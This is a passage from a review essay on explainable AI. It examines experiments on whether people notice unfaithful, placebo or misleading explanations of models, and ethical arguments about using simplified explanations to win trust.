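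Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measured the curve most clearly, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on computer code and forced most of the models' connections to be zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, they then removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do the task to a required standard. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by keeping more connections, which is very close to the curve Gilpin and colleagues described. At any given level of accuracy, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

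One of these circuits also passed Gilpin's test of completeness by letting the researchers anticipate behaviour in a new situation. The circuit kept track of nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did so in the circuit, in the full model, and in ordinary models of similar ability.

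But training these sparse models involves a trade-off, because removing more connections from a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but also makes it less capable. Larger models improve both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still calls it challenging to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections.

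Gao and colleagues also caution that a circuit's size is only a proxy for how well people can understand it. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

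## Do people approve of explanations that tell them little or mislead them?

A lender can count the cases in which "approve if C" disagrees with its model, but an applicant sees only the rule. If applicants could still tell when an explanation was less faithful and rated it lower, the warnings would matter much less. Several researchers have tested this by giving people explanations that were deliberately wrong or contained no information.

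Other researchers have tested whether explanations lead people to accept a model's wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is a different mistake from approving of an uninformative or misleading explanation, and a person can make either one without the other.

### Two mistakes

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who has repaid an earlier loan, or who has both a high income and low debts. It approves an applicant with a high income, heavy debts and a repaid loan. A loan officer reviewing the decision reads that the model approved the applicant because of the income, and finds this convincing. The explanation is false, since the model would have refused the same applicant without the earlier loan. The decision may still be a good one if the applicant repays the new loan.

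Suppose the model approves someone who repaid an earlier loan but has since lost their job and will default. The explanation "because they repaid an earlier loan" describes the model accurately. An officer who reads it and lets the approval stand has accepted a wrong answer, but believes nothing false about the model.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make this distinction for the explanations that language models give of their own answers. A model can faithfully explain a wrong answer, or give a convincing explanation that leaves out what influenced its answer. They consider the second case more worrying because plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness. But the studies they then cite found that people were persuaded by explanations of wrong answers, which is a different problem from failing to notice that an explanation is unfaithful.

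Lipton, Herman, and Gilpin and colleagues warned about explanations that misdescribe the model. Accepting wrong answers may do more direct harm, but it supports their warnings only if the explanations were also unfaithful to the model. Experimenters who study wrong answers often don't measure faithfulness, because it is much harder to check than whether an answer is right.

### Explanations with nothing in them

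A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but gives no information about the model. Experimenters use it to measure how much of an explanation's effect comes merely from receiving one, much as medical researchers use a sugar pill.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran an experiment with 796 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw bar charts of how much two models that predicted Airbnb prices relied on features such as the number of bedrooms, and picked the model they thought would be more accurate. One group's bars showed random numbers instead. This group chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people who saw charts made with SHAP and 50.9% for people who saw the weights of a simple model called ridge regression.

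When the data included some extra features, people with random charts were right 60.2% of the time, although the charts could not have helped them. Dinu and colleagues suspected that these people had picked the model with the smaller error on the screen, which would have been correct in six of the ten comparisons. Without this placebo group, readers could easily have mistaken a 60% success rate for a benefit of the explanations. But the experiment measured which model people chose, so it doesn't show whether they liked the random charts.

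In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked participants to work out the best age to start claiming Social Security, the American public pension. Some received no explanations, some received placebo explanations, and some received explanations they could use. People with useful explanations did significantly better than both other groups on objective measures of understanding, but they were no more satisfied than people with placebos.

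The same team got a similar result with puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). Useful explanations led to higher puzzle scores than placebo explanations did, but not to significantly greater satisfaction. The researchers concluded that an explanation's quality does not affect satisfaction as long as the explanation seems relevant to the task.

That is too strong, because people who received placebos were not significantly more satisfied than people who received no explanation at all. The empty explanations may have fooled them, or satisfaction scores may have changed little with explanations of any kind. The useful explanations also taught people about pensions and puzzles. So these experiments are good evidence that satisfaction is a poor guide to how much someone has learned about a task, but they don't test whether people notice when an explanation misdescribes a model.

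### Heatmaps in the wrong place

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this much more directly. They controlled how inaccurate each explanation was and measured what people could do with it and what they thought of it.

The study's 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at line graphs and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The researchers made each graph by drawing a random wiggly line and adding a peak (for class A) or a valley (for class B) somewhere along it. The added part covered 15% of the graph's length. The random line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so it was hard to tell by eye which one mattered. A heatmap coloured the part of the graph on which the AI had supposedly based its decision.

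The researchers assigned every class by their own rule rather than using a real AI, so they knew what a correct explanation would highlight. To make an explanation less correct, they moved the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the part that determined the class. Each person saw only one level of correctness, and the heatmaps looked equally sharp and colourful at every level.

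Participants practised on 20 graphs, with feedback on each, and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without feedback. In this task, known as forward simulation, someone who guessed would be right half the time. Even a perfect heatmap did not reveal the answer, because it showed where to look but not whether to expect a peak or a valley. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

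| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Inaccurate heatmaps clearly made people worse at predicting the AI. At 70% correctness, their predictions were only slightly better than chance, so moving the heatmap further made little difference. Lowering correctness from 100% to 85% reduced accuracy by an estimated 6.6 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2.

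The averages obscure large differences between people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Only 12 of the 23 people who did well could describe the pattern the AI used, although it may just have been hard to put into words.

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, and their ratings fell much less than their performance did. Among people with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of people in the 70% group and 37% of those in the 55% group, who were doing little better than guessing.

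Baer and colleagues then checked whether people who gave higher ratings also predicted better. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. With fully correct heatmaps, the correlations for the five statements ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. At every lower level of correctness, they were close to zero, with two exceptions. The statement about helpfulness had correlations of 0.25 in the 85% group and 0.22 in the 55% group, which the researchers attributed to chance.

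Luck probably explains part of this pattern. If everyone in a group guesses on 20 questions, luck alone will give their scores a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 13 points in the 70% group and 12.5 in the 55% group, so most of the differences between people in these groups were probably luck, which no rating could have tracked. The 85% group is more informative. Its standard deviation was 18 points, so some people really were better than others, yet most of their ratings had almost no relation to their performance.

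Even with fully correct heatmaps, ratings were informative only when they came from people who had worked out what was going on. The correlations between ratings and scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.33 among the 23 high scorers, and from −0.15 to 0.10 among the other 28 people. These groups are small, and splitting people by score tends to weaken any correlation with score, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The correlations were also exploratory, whereas the researchers had planned the accuracy comparisons in advance.

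This is good evidence that an individual's approval of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it has informed them. But the groups with more accurate heatmaps still tended to give somewhat better ratings, so it isn't evidence that people prefer misleading explanations. A researcher who compared the average ratings of large groups might well have picked the more accurate heatmaps.

The experiment also didn't test the effect of people's existing beliefs about a model, which were the main cause of Herman's concern. Baer and colleagues deliberately chose abstract graphs that nobody had beliefs about. People may do worse when a false explanation matches what they expected.

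### Believing wrong predictions about birds

Evidence that people also find explanations of wrong predictions convincing goes back further. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 small studies with 950 people in total. In some of them, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of a classifier's prediction, but not the name of the predicted class, and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the best-known result, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

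The 60% figure is an average over four explanation methods, all tested on photographs of birds and two also on photographs of everyday objects. The individual results ranged from 53.6% to 67.2%. The average for correct predictions was about 71%, so people were only slightly able to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The study had no comparison group without explanations, because people shown only a photograph and a hidden label would have had nothing to judge. We therefore can't tell from the 60% how much of people's belief came from the explanations.

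It also doesn't measure how faithful the explanations are. One of the four methods, BagNet, is a classifier that draws a heatmap for every possible class, adds up the values in each one and predicts the class with the highest total. Its heatmaps are part of the calculation, so they are about as faithful as an explanation can be. People still believed 57.6% of its wrong predictions about birds and 64.4% of those about everyday objects.

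### The most helpful account of an answer

Both mistakes come up in a study of language models. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation, but few could solve such problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a basic payment.

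The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long stretch of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** no explanation.
- **Trace:** the full reasoning that R1 had written.
- **Summary:** a version of the trace in fewer than 250 words, written by another model.
- **Justification:** up to 250 words on why the answer was correct, written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek V3.
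- **Both sides:** reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

After each judgment, everyone who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The last column of the table gives the researchers' "false trust" rate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Condition | Found it helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
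|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | (not asked) | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Justification | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Both sides | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The helpfulness ratings are relevant to the first mistake, approving an explanation that misdescribes the model. People gave the best ratings to the justifications, which V3 wrote after seeing only the problem and R1's answer. V3 was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. A justification could therefore give good reasons for an answer, but no information about how R1 had reached it. People gave the worst ratings to the traces, which R1 wrote while working toward the answer.

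This is very close to what Lipton feared. If a company chose between these explanations by asking users which one best helped them understand the AI, it would choose the one written without any knowledge of how the AI worked.

People may not have rejected a true explanation in favour of a false one, because research cited by Palod and colleagues suggests that traces aren't faithful accounts of a model's calculations either. People may also have rated traces badly because they are long and messy. Length can't be the only reason, though, because the summaries had about the same length limit as the justifications and still did much worse.

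The effect on wrong answers is less clear than the paper's conclusions suggest. According to its abstract, both traces and justifications made people accept more answers, whether or not they were correct. But people with traces accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, almost the same as people who saw no explanation. People with justifications accepted 58.0%, 3.8 points more than people who saw no explanation. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 7 points, and it may be larger because the same person made several of the judgments. Even the 7-point drop for people who saw both sides could be due to chance.

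The increase for right answers was much bigger. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points, and justifications raised it by 13.6. If these explanations persuaded people, they seem to have persuaded them mostly of things that were true. People who saw traces judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, the same as people who saw both sides, while people who saw only the answer judged 53.8% correctly. On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with traces and 46.7% with only the answer.

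The false trust rate is also confusing, because it was highest when people saw no explanation. The rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it also depends on how many right answers people accept. If people judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers, those who see only the answers accept about 60 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones, which gives a rate of 54 out of 114, or 47%. Those who also read justifications accept 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones, so their rate is lower, at 58 out of 132, or 44%, even though they accept more wrong answers.

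Palod and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, which their table contradicts. They suggest that false trust was high without explanations because people who knew little about the subject could not tell good answers from bad ones. If so, the explanations helped them at least somewhat.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they did not. They also judged answers correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). Perhaps helpful-looking traces made people too trusting, but people who already thought an answer was right may also have been more inclined to call its trace helpful, and the experiment can't separate the two.

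### Following the AI more often

Marusich and colleagues ran a larger experiment on whether people accept wrong answers, in which the United States Army's research laboratory took part. They varied GPT-4o's explanations from neutral to extremely persuasive. The style made no significant difference to accuracy, but the researchers also measured how often people followed the AI.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would follow the AI more and judge less accurately as the explanations became more persuasive. Neither happened. People followed the AI significantly more often when they read neutral explanations than when they saw only its prediction. The increase for persuasive explanations fell just short of significance. With extremely persuasive explanations, the effect seemed to weaken, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language hard to believe. People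 who read these explanations also took longer to decide.

With explanations, people followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the increase was at least as large when it was wrong. Without explanations, they were noticeably better at following only its correct predictions.

People can follow more wrong predictions without becoming less accurate overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and that explanations lead people to follow it in three more of these cases and in three more of the 30 where it is wrong. They gain three correct judgments and lose three, so their overall accuracy stays the same, but the rate at which they accept wrong predictions rises by 10 percentage points. An experimenter who reported only overall accuracy would see no effect.

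This fits the usual worry about wrong answers better than the results of Palod and colleagues do. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, which should have helped them notice the AI's mistakes. But the analysis of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, and GPT-4o was arguing in good faith for its own predictions. Nobody measured whether the explanations were faithful to GPT-4o, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether people approve of unfaithful ones.

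### Reassuring text, judged by language models

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,730 judgments about explanations of an energy forecast, all made by language models rather than people. The explanations scored high for plausibility and coherence but did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. This result is consistent with the warnings, but the study did not test how people judge explanations.

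The forecasting model predicted a French household's electricity use for the coming week from its use in earlier weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now well behind the best models, turned SHAP's numbers into readable text. The same two models then judged the text, in place of the non-expert readers such text is meant for.

In one experiment, the judges estimated the size of the error in a forecast. They always saw the forecast, the data behind it and SHAP's numbers. Some also saw the text for that week, and others saw a placebo, the text for a different week. They chose the right size 45.0% of the time with no text, 47.9% with the real text and 45.8% with the placebo. None of these differences was significant. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the real text and 3.90 with the placebo.

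Lukassen and colleagues infer that the presence of text raised the judges' confidence and that its content did not matter. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The rise with the real text was significant but only 0.14 of a point. The rise with the placebo just missed significance, and it did not clearly differ from the rise with the real text. In another experiment with the same task, adding SHAP's numbers and the model's error statistics raised confidence from 3.33 to 3.81. Adding the text as well raised it to 3.92, which was not a significant increase.

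The effect was much larger in the fifth experiment. The researchers falsified the household's past electricity use, making it too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, and ran the forecasting model on the false figures. The judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable. They recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts without text, but only 15% with it. Their acceptance of reliable forecasts rose slightly with text, from 95.0% to 98.3%.

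The text in this experiment faithfully described how the forecasting model had used the figures it received, but it presented the result as sensible when the figures were absurd for the season. Even a perfect fidelity score would not have protected the judges, who made the second of the two mistakes, like the loan officer who accepted an accurate account of a bad approval.

Lukassen and colleagues think the effects could be larger in people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent writing. Nobody has checked this for these tasks. A language model reporting a confidence of 4 out of 5 may be nothing like a person feeling reassured, so for now these experiments are mainly a reason to run the same tests on people.

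### Explanations that help people predict a model

Other experiments give a more favourable picture of plausible text. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers help human and language-model judges predict what the models will do next.

Participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, along with the answer of a "robot", which was GPT-4. They then predicted the robot's answer to a changed version of the question, such as one about a sports car. The researchers told them to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own. The study used 50 questions with seven variations of each, and compared predictions made with and without the robot's explanation.

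Both people and the language models predicted the answers more accurately when they had the explanation. Averaged across question types, the weaker of two model judges improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one by about 15. Some of this gain may have come from answering more often, since the judges could decide that they had too little information to make a prediction. It made little difference to the model judges whether the explanation was the reasoning written before the answer or a justification written afterwards.

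This is evidence that such explanations aren't only for show, but it doesn't prove that they are faithful. An explanation that mentions how fast a cheetah runs makes the question about the sports car easier for anybody, and a capable model will usually get that question right too. People could therefore have predicted GPT-4's answers better because they had learned a fact about cheetahs, without learning how GPT-4 reasons.

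Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried to reduce this problem by using new cases very similar to the original ones. For example, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. A predictor then had to predict the model's decision about another patient from the same real dataset who differed in at most two respects. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets. The predictors were five language models, so no people took part in this study either.

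They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}}{1 - \text{accuracy without it}}$$

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of the 30 points available, or 30%. Average gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The gains were largest for predictions of diabetes, at 43%, and smallest for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, at 6%.

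In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading the explanation. One such explanation came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Many people would probably accept the principle as the reason for the first choice, but it wrongly implied that the model would also drive straight on after the swap.

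Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If a model has information about its own workings, its own explanation should be more useful than the substitute. The models' own explanations were more useful, but only slightly. For the strongest models in each of five families, the average gain was 30% to 36% with the model's own explanation and 28% to 33% with the substitute.

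That small advantage is evidence against the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that language models have no access to the processes behind their answers. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a second model that was given no information about the first except its answer. Capable models probably tend to weigh the facts of a case in similar ways, so good reasons for an answer help to predict what any of them will answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the justifications that people rated most helpful were also of this kind, because V3 wrote them without information about how R1 had reached its answers.

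## Is it wrong to win trust with a simplified explanation?

The experiments with placebo explanations and misplaced heatmaps measured how much people fail to notice, not whether a company would be wrong to exploit this. Herman raised that ethical issue in 2017, asking, "When is it unethical to manipulate an explanation to better persuade users?" Herman also asked how researchers should balance transparency and ethics against their wish to make models interpretable.

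Herman left both questions open and did not call persuasive explanations unethical in general. Descriptive explanations serve transparency because they tell people more about how a system works. But Herman also counted users' trust and understanding among the ethical reasons for explaining models, and thought both depend on how people think and what they prefer. A designer may have to give up some transparency to gain trust and understanding, or the reverse.

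### Gilpin's charge

Gilpin and colleagues repeated both questions in 2018 and answered the first. They called it "fundamentally unethical" to win trust with a simplified account of a complex system when users cannot understand the account's limitations. They thought it worse if the designer had optimised the explanation to hide the system's undesirable attributes.

Their reason was that such explanations are misleading and may result in users "justifiably" drawing dangerous or unfounded conclusions. The word "justifiably" puts the blame on whoever supplied the explanation, since a careful reader could make the same mistake. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

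1. Some explanations simplify a complex system in ways whose limits users cannot understand.
2. People who rely on such an explanation may reasonably come to believe something false or dangerous.
3. It is wrong to put people in that position in order to gain their trust.
4. It is therefore wrong to offer such an explanation in order to increase trust.

The conclusion needs the third step, although Gilpin and colleagues did not state it. Elsewhere in the paper, they list gaining users' trust among the things explainable models should be able to do, so they did not object to trust itself.

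The charge applies to a simplified explanation only under several conditions. Suppose our lender publishes the rule "approve if you have repaid an earlier loan", although its model also approves some first-time borrowers. Gilpin and colleagues have no complaint if the lender discloses this exception and applicants understand it. The charge applies if the lender omits the exception and uses the rule to make the model seem straightforward and fair. It would be worse if the model also marked down members of an ethnic minority and the lender chose the rule because it didn't mention them.

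Gilpin and colleagues' condition about trust doesn't fit well with the reason they gave. A first-time borrower who reads the short rule and doesn't apply misses out on a loan, whether the lender wanted to win trust or only to save space on its website. If the explanation is wrong because it misleads people, the lender's motive can make it worse but can't be the whole problem. Gilpin and colleagues could reply that trust does extra damage because people who trust a system stop checking it.

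It is also unclear what it means for users to be unable to understand the limitations. The lender may never have disclosed them, or may have disclosed them in terms applicants can't follow. Gilpin's wording covers both cases, so a lender can't meet the condition just by publishing a disclaimer that applicants can't understand.

### Who benefits from the explanation?

Weller had approached the ethics from another direction the year before, by distinguishing an explanation's *audience* from its *beneficiary*. Weller listed eight purposes that transparency can serve. Six are broadly good for society as long as the explanations are faithful:

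- helping developers to debug and improve a system;
- giving users a sense of what it will do in new situations;
- making society comfortable with its strengths and limits;
- letting someone check and challenge a decision about them;
- letting an expert, such as a regulator, audit what happened after an accident;
- helping people to monitor and test its safety.

The other two purposes benefit the *deployer*, the company or body that owns and releases the system. One is to make users comfortable with a decision so that they keep using the system. The other is to lead them to act, as when Amazon explains why it recommends a product in the hope that they will buy it.

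An explanation given for one of these reasons can still be true and useful to the reader. But the deployer gains when the reader feels comfortable or buys something, even if the explanation is bad, so the deployer has less reason to give a good one. Weller also pointed out that a deployer could choose, from a large set of faithful explanations, the one that best served its own goals.

This last point goes beyond Gilpin's charge because it doesn't depend on simplification. It is also hard to reconcile with Weller's own definition of a faithful explanation, which conveys a true understanding "without hiding important details". Even a completely true explanation isn't faithful in that sense if the deployer's choice leaves out something important. Weller acknowledged that this notion of faithfulness was hard to define precisely.

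### The copying machine

Weller's evidence that an empty explanation might soothe users came from a psychology experiment that didn't involve computers. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Weller reported that 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and 94% when given a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and called the conclusion "startling".

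Those figures cover only small favours, where the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. Weller left out the results for large favours, where the empty reason had no effect.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues had predicted this difference. They thought people respond to a small request out of habit, and that anything phrased as a reason is enough to trigger the habit. They expected people to pay attention to the reason itself when agreeing would take some effort.

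For small favours, 14 of 15 people complied when given the empty reason, compared with 9 of 15 without it, a difference of five people. A blog post about the study, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts this difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. With small and large favours combined, the difference is 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, which could easily be chance. The post argues that with so many possible comparisons in a small study, one was likely to look impressive. This objection is a little too harsh, since Langer and colleagues say they had planned the comparison for small favours, but the estimate is still very imprecise.

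In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes later tried variations on the experiment at other copying machines. According to the abstract quoted in the blog post, people were less willing to help someone who didn't want to wait than someone who felt really sick, so they were listening to the reasons. Two of the studies failed to reproduce the original result, but these were only partial replications with different wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

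If the original pattern is real, it suggests that people would accept empty explanations mainly when little is at stake, as when a music service explains why it picked a song. Someone refused a mortgage is more like the people who were asked for a large favour. But letting a stranger use a copier is very different from accepting a computer's decision, and this experiment can't show how far the comparison holds.

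### Every explanation leaves something out

An obvious reply to Gilpin and colleagues is that every explanation leaves something out, so leaving things out can't be wrong in itself. A person can explain why they opened a window without describing their nervous system, and no one would accuse them of deceit.

Gilpin and colleagues can accept this, because people know that an everyday explanation is partial and can ask Mr Jones a further question. The charge Gilpin and colleagues make is against explanations whose limits the user can't understand, so the reply only shows that the charge needs that condition.

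The reply also makes the second part of their charge more important. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) that one decision usually has several valid explanations. In their invented example, a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more than $3,000, been in her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. The bank deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

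Both explanations are correct. If the woman made all three changes, the model would approve her, so the bank could claim its explanation was technically accurate. But she would probably conclude that her finances were the problem and would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

The bank's explanation is also more complicated than the one the bank concealed, since it lists three changes instead of one. Simplification therefore isn't what makes it misleading. An explanation can "hide undesirable attributes" without being simpler than the alternatives. Gilpin and colleagues presented hiding as a worse form of simplifying to gain trust, but it is better to treat it as a separate wrong.

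Martens and colleagues give another example, in which a manufacturer blames an accident involving its self-driving car on road conditions and human error. Both contributed, but the explanation leaves out the car's delayed braking. As in the case of Mr Jones, the omission matters if knowing the missing cause would have changed the audience's judgment. Knowing about Mr Jones's nervous system would not have changed anyone's view of the open window.

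### False in detail, but useful

Scientists often learn from descriptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they had no size and did not attract one another, yet it predicts the pressure of ordinary air very well. Several philosophers have argued that post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models can be useful in the same way.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) responds to Rudin's argument that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. Oh proposes *bounded factivity*, which means accepting an explanation as true within limits that its users explicitly acknowledge. Users have to know where and how the explanation departs from the truth and test what it suggests.

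Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. They trained models to recognise the disease in images of pancreas tissue and used post-hoc methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The results suggested that islets, the cell clusters that produce insulin and other hormones, lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The researchers then measured these distances and found a statistically significant association with diabetes after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

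In this case, the explanation could have misdescribed the model and still led to a true discovery, because the researchers were using the model to learn about diabetes and could check the tissue. A loan applicant, by contrast, wants to know why this particular model refused them, and has only the explanation to go on.

Oh therefore grants Gilpin and colleagues almost everything they asked for. Both sides accept simplified explanations if users know what the limits are, and Oh does not defend them if users don't. Oh also restricts the argument to scientific uses, leaves ethical obligations aside, and admits that bounded factivity does not yet have measurable criteria. Without them, it is hard to say how much a lender would have to disclose.

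The comparison with science doesn't vindicate current explanation methods, either, because a false description can resemble the ideal gas law without being a good idealization. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan agrees that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. But after examining the leading methods for ranking the importance of features and for suggesting changes that would alter an output, Sullivan concludes that they suffer from "idealization failure" and proposes remedies.

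### Faithful explanations that nobody can use

A designer can also fail people by giving them an explanation that is accurate but too hard to understand. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives SHAP values for the 20 most important features, doesn't understand them, and ignores a model that would have greatly improved the bank's lending.

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues make this case about software that detects fake product reviews in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026). Explanations of such software often highlight the words that most influenced its decision. But fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the highlighted words often reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to a shopper.

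The researchers interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews. The interviewees looked for details of personal experience, a coherent story, believable emotions and signs of the reviewer's intentions. The researchers then had a language model write explanations that referred to such cues. In a test with 166 participants, these explanations did better than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

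This is good evidence that people prefer explanations in familiar terms, but the ratings can't show whether the explanations were faithful. If the detector had relied on word statistics, a fluent explanation about the reviewer's unconvincing emotions could have been false and still been rated highly. By asking for cues that people already use, the researchers made their explanations easier to understand, but they also created the conditions Herman worried about. Shoppers who trusted the detector because of such an explanation might have no way to learn the detector's limits, the situation Gilpin and colleagues condemned.

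Still, the objection exposes a gap in the remedy proposed by Gilpin and colleagues. They wanted systems to offer more detailed descriptions alongside the simple ones, but more detail wouldn't help the credit officer. For some models and users, there may be no explanation that is both simple enough to follow and clear about its limits.

Gilpin's charge rules out using a simplified explanation to win trust in such a model, but it doesn't rule out using the model. A developer could give people other grounds for trust, such as the results of safety tests. Weller similarly suggested that it might make sense to use self-driving cars without fully understanding how they worked if they passed thorough tests, like those for aircraft autopilots, and accidents were extremely rare.

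### Hiding race and gender from law students

Gilpin's worst case, an explanation optimised to hide something, is easy to produce. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) produced such explanations in *How do I fool you?* for a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They used records of about 32,000 defendants from American state courts.

The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted it to consider whether the defendant had previously been in jail and whether the defendant had previously failed to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students most wanted.

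Next, they adapted a program that writes if-then rules to imitate a model. They could exclude certain facts from the rules and favor others, while still requiring the rules to match the model's predictions closely. They used the program to make three explanations of the same model. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

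| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and both wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with both wanted facts, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, and 9.1% is one person in eleven. The paper's headline figure, that the last explanation made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, is therefore very imprecise. The gap between roughly one person in ten and seven or more in ten is still too large to attribute to chance. But the gap between 70% and 88% could be chance, so it is unclear whether mentioning the wanted facts increased trust beyond the effect of leaving out race and gender.

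The explanation that won the most trust was deceptive, but it agreed with the model only 0.7 percentage points less often than the most faithful of the three. The gap was small because other facts about the defendants were correlated with race and gender and could stand in for them.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead in this way. Suppose everyone in one district belongs to an ethnic minority and nobody elsewhere does. If a lender's model refuses everyone from the minority, the rule "refuse people from that district" will match the model's decision for every applicant.

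The misleading explanation was also longer than the model, with eight rules to the model's six. It still misled people by what it left out, as in the case of the woman refused a loan.

The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. This implied that the model might not use the facts in the rules, but most of those who saw an explanation without race or gender trusted the model anyway. This supports the stricter reading of Gilpin's condition, which requires that the user understand the limitation and doesn't accept a general warning as enough.

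Six other students could explore different explanations of the same model, including ones that showed how it treated different groups, and only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging for Gilpin's proposal to let people ask for more detail, but six people are too few to show how much that helps.

### Persuading people to take a slower route

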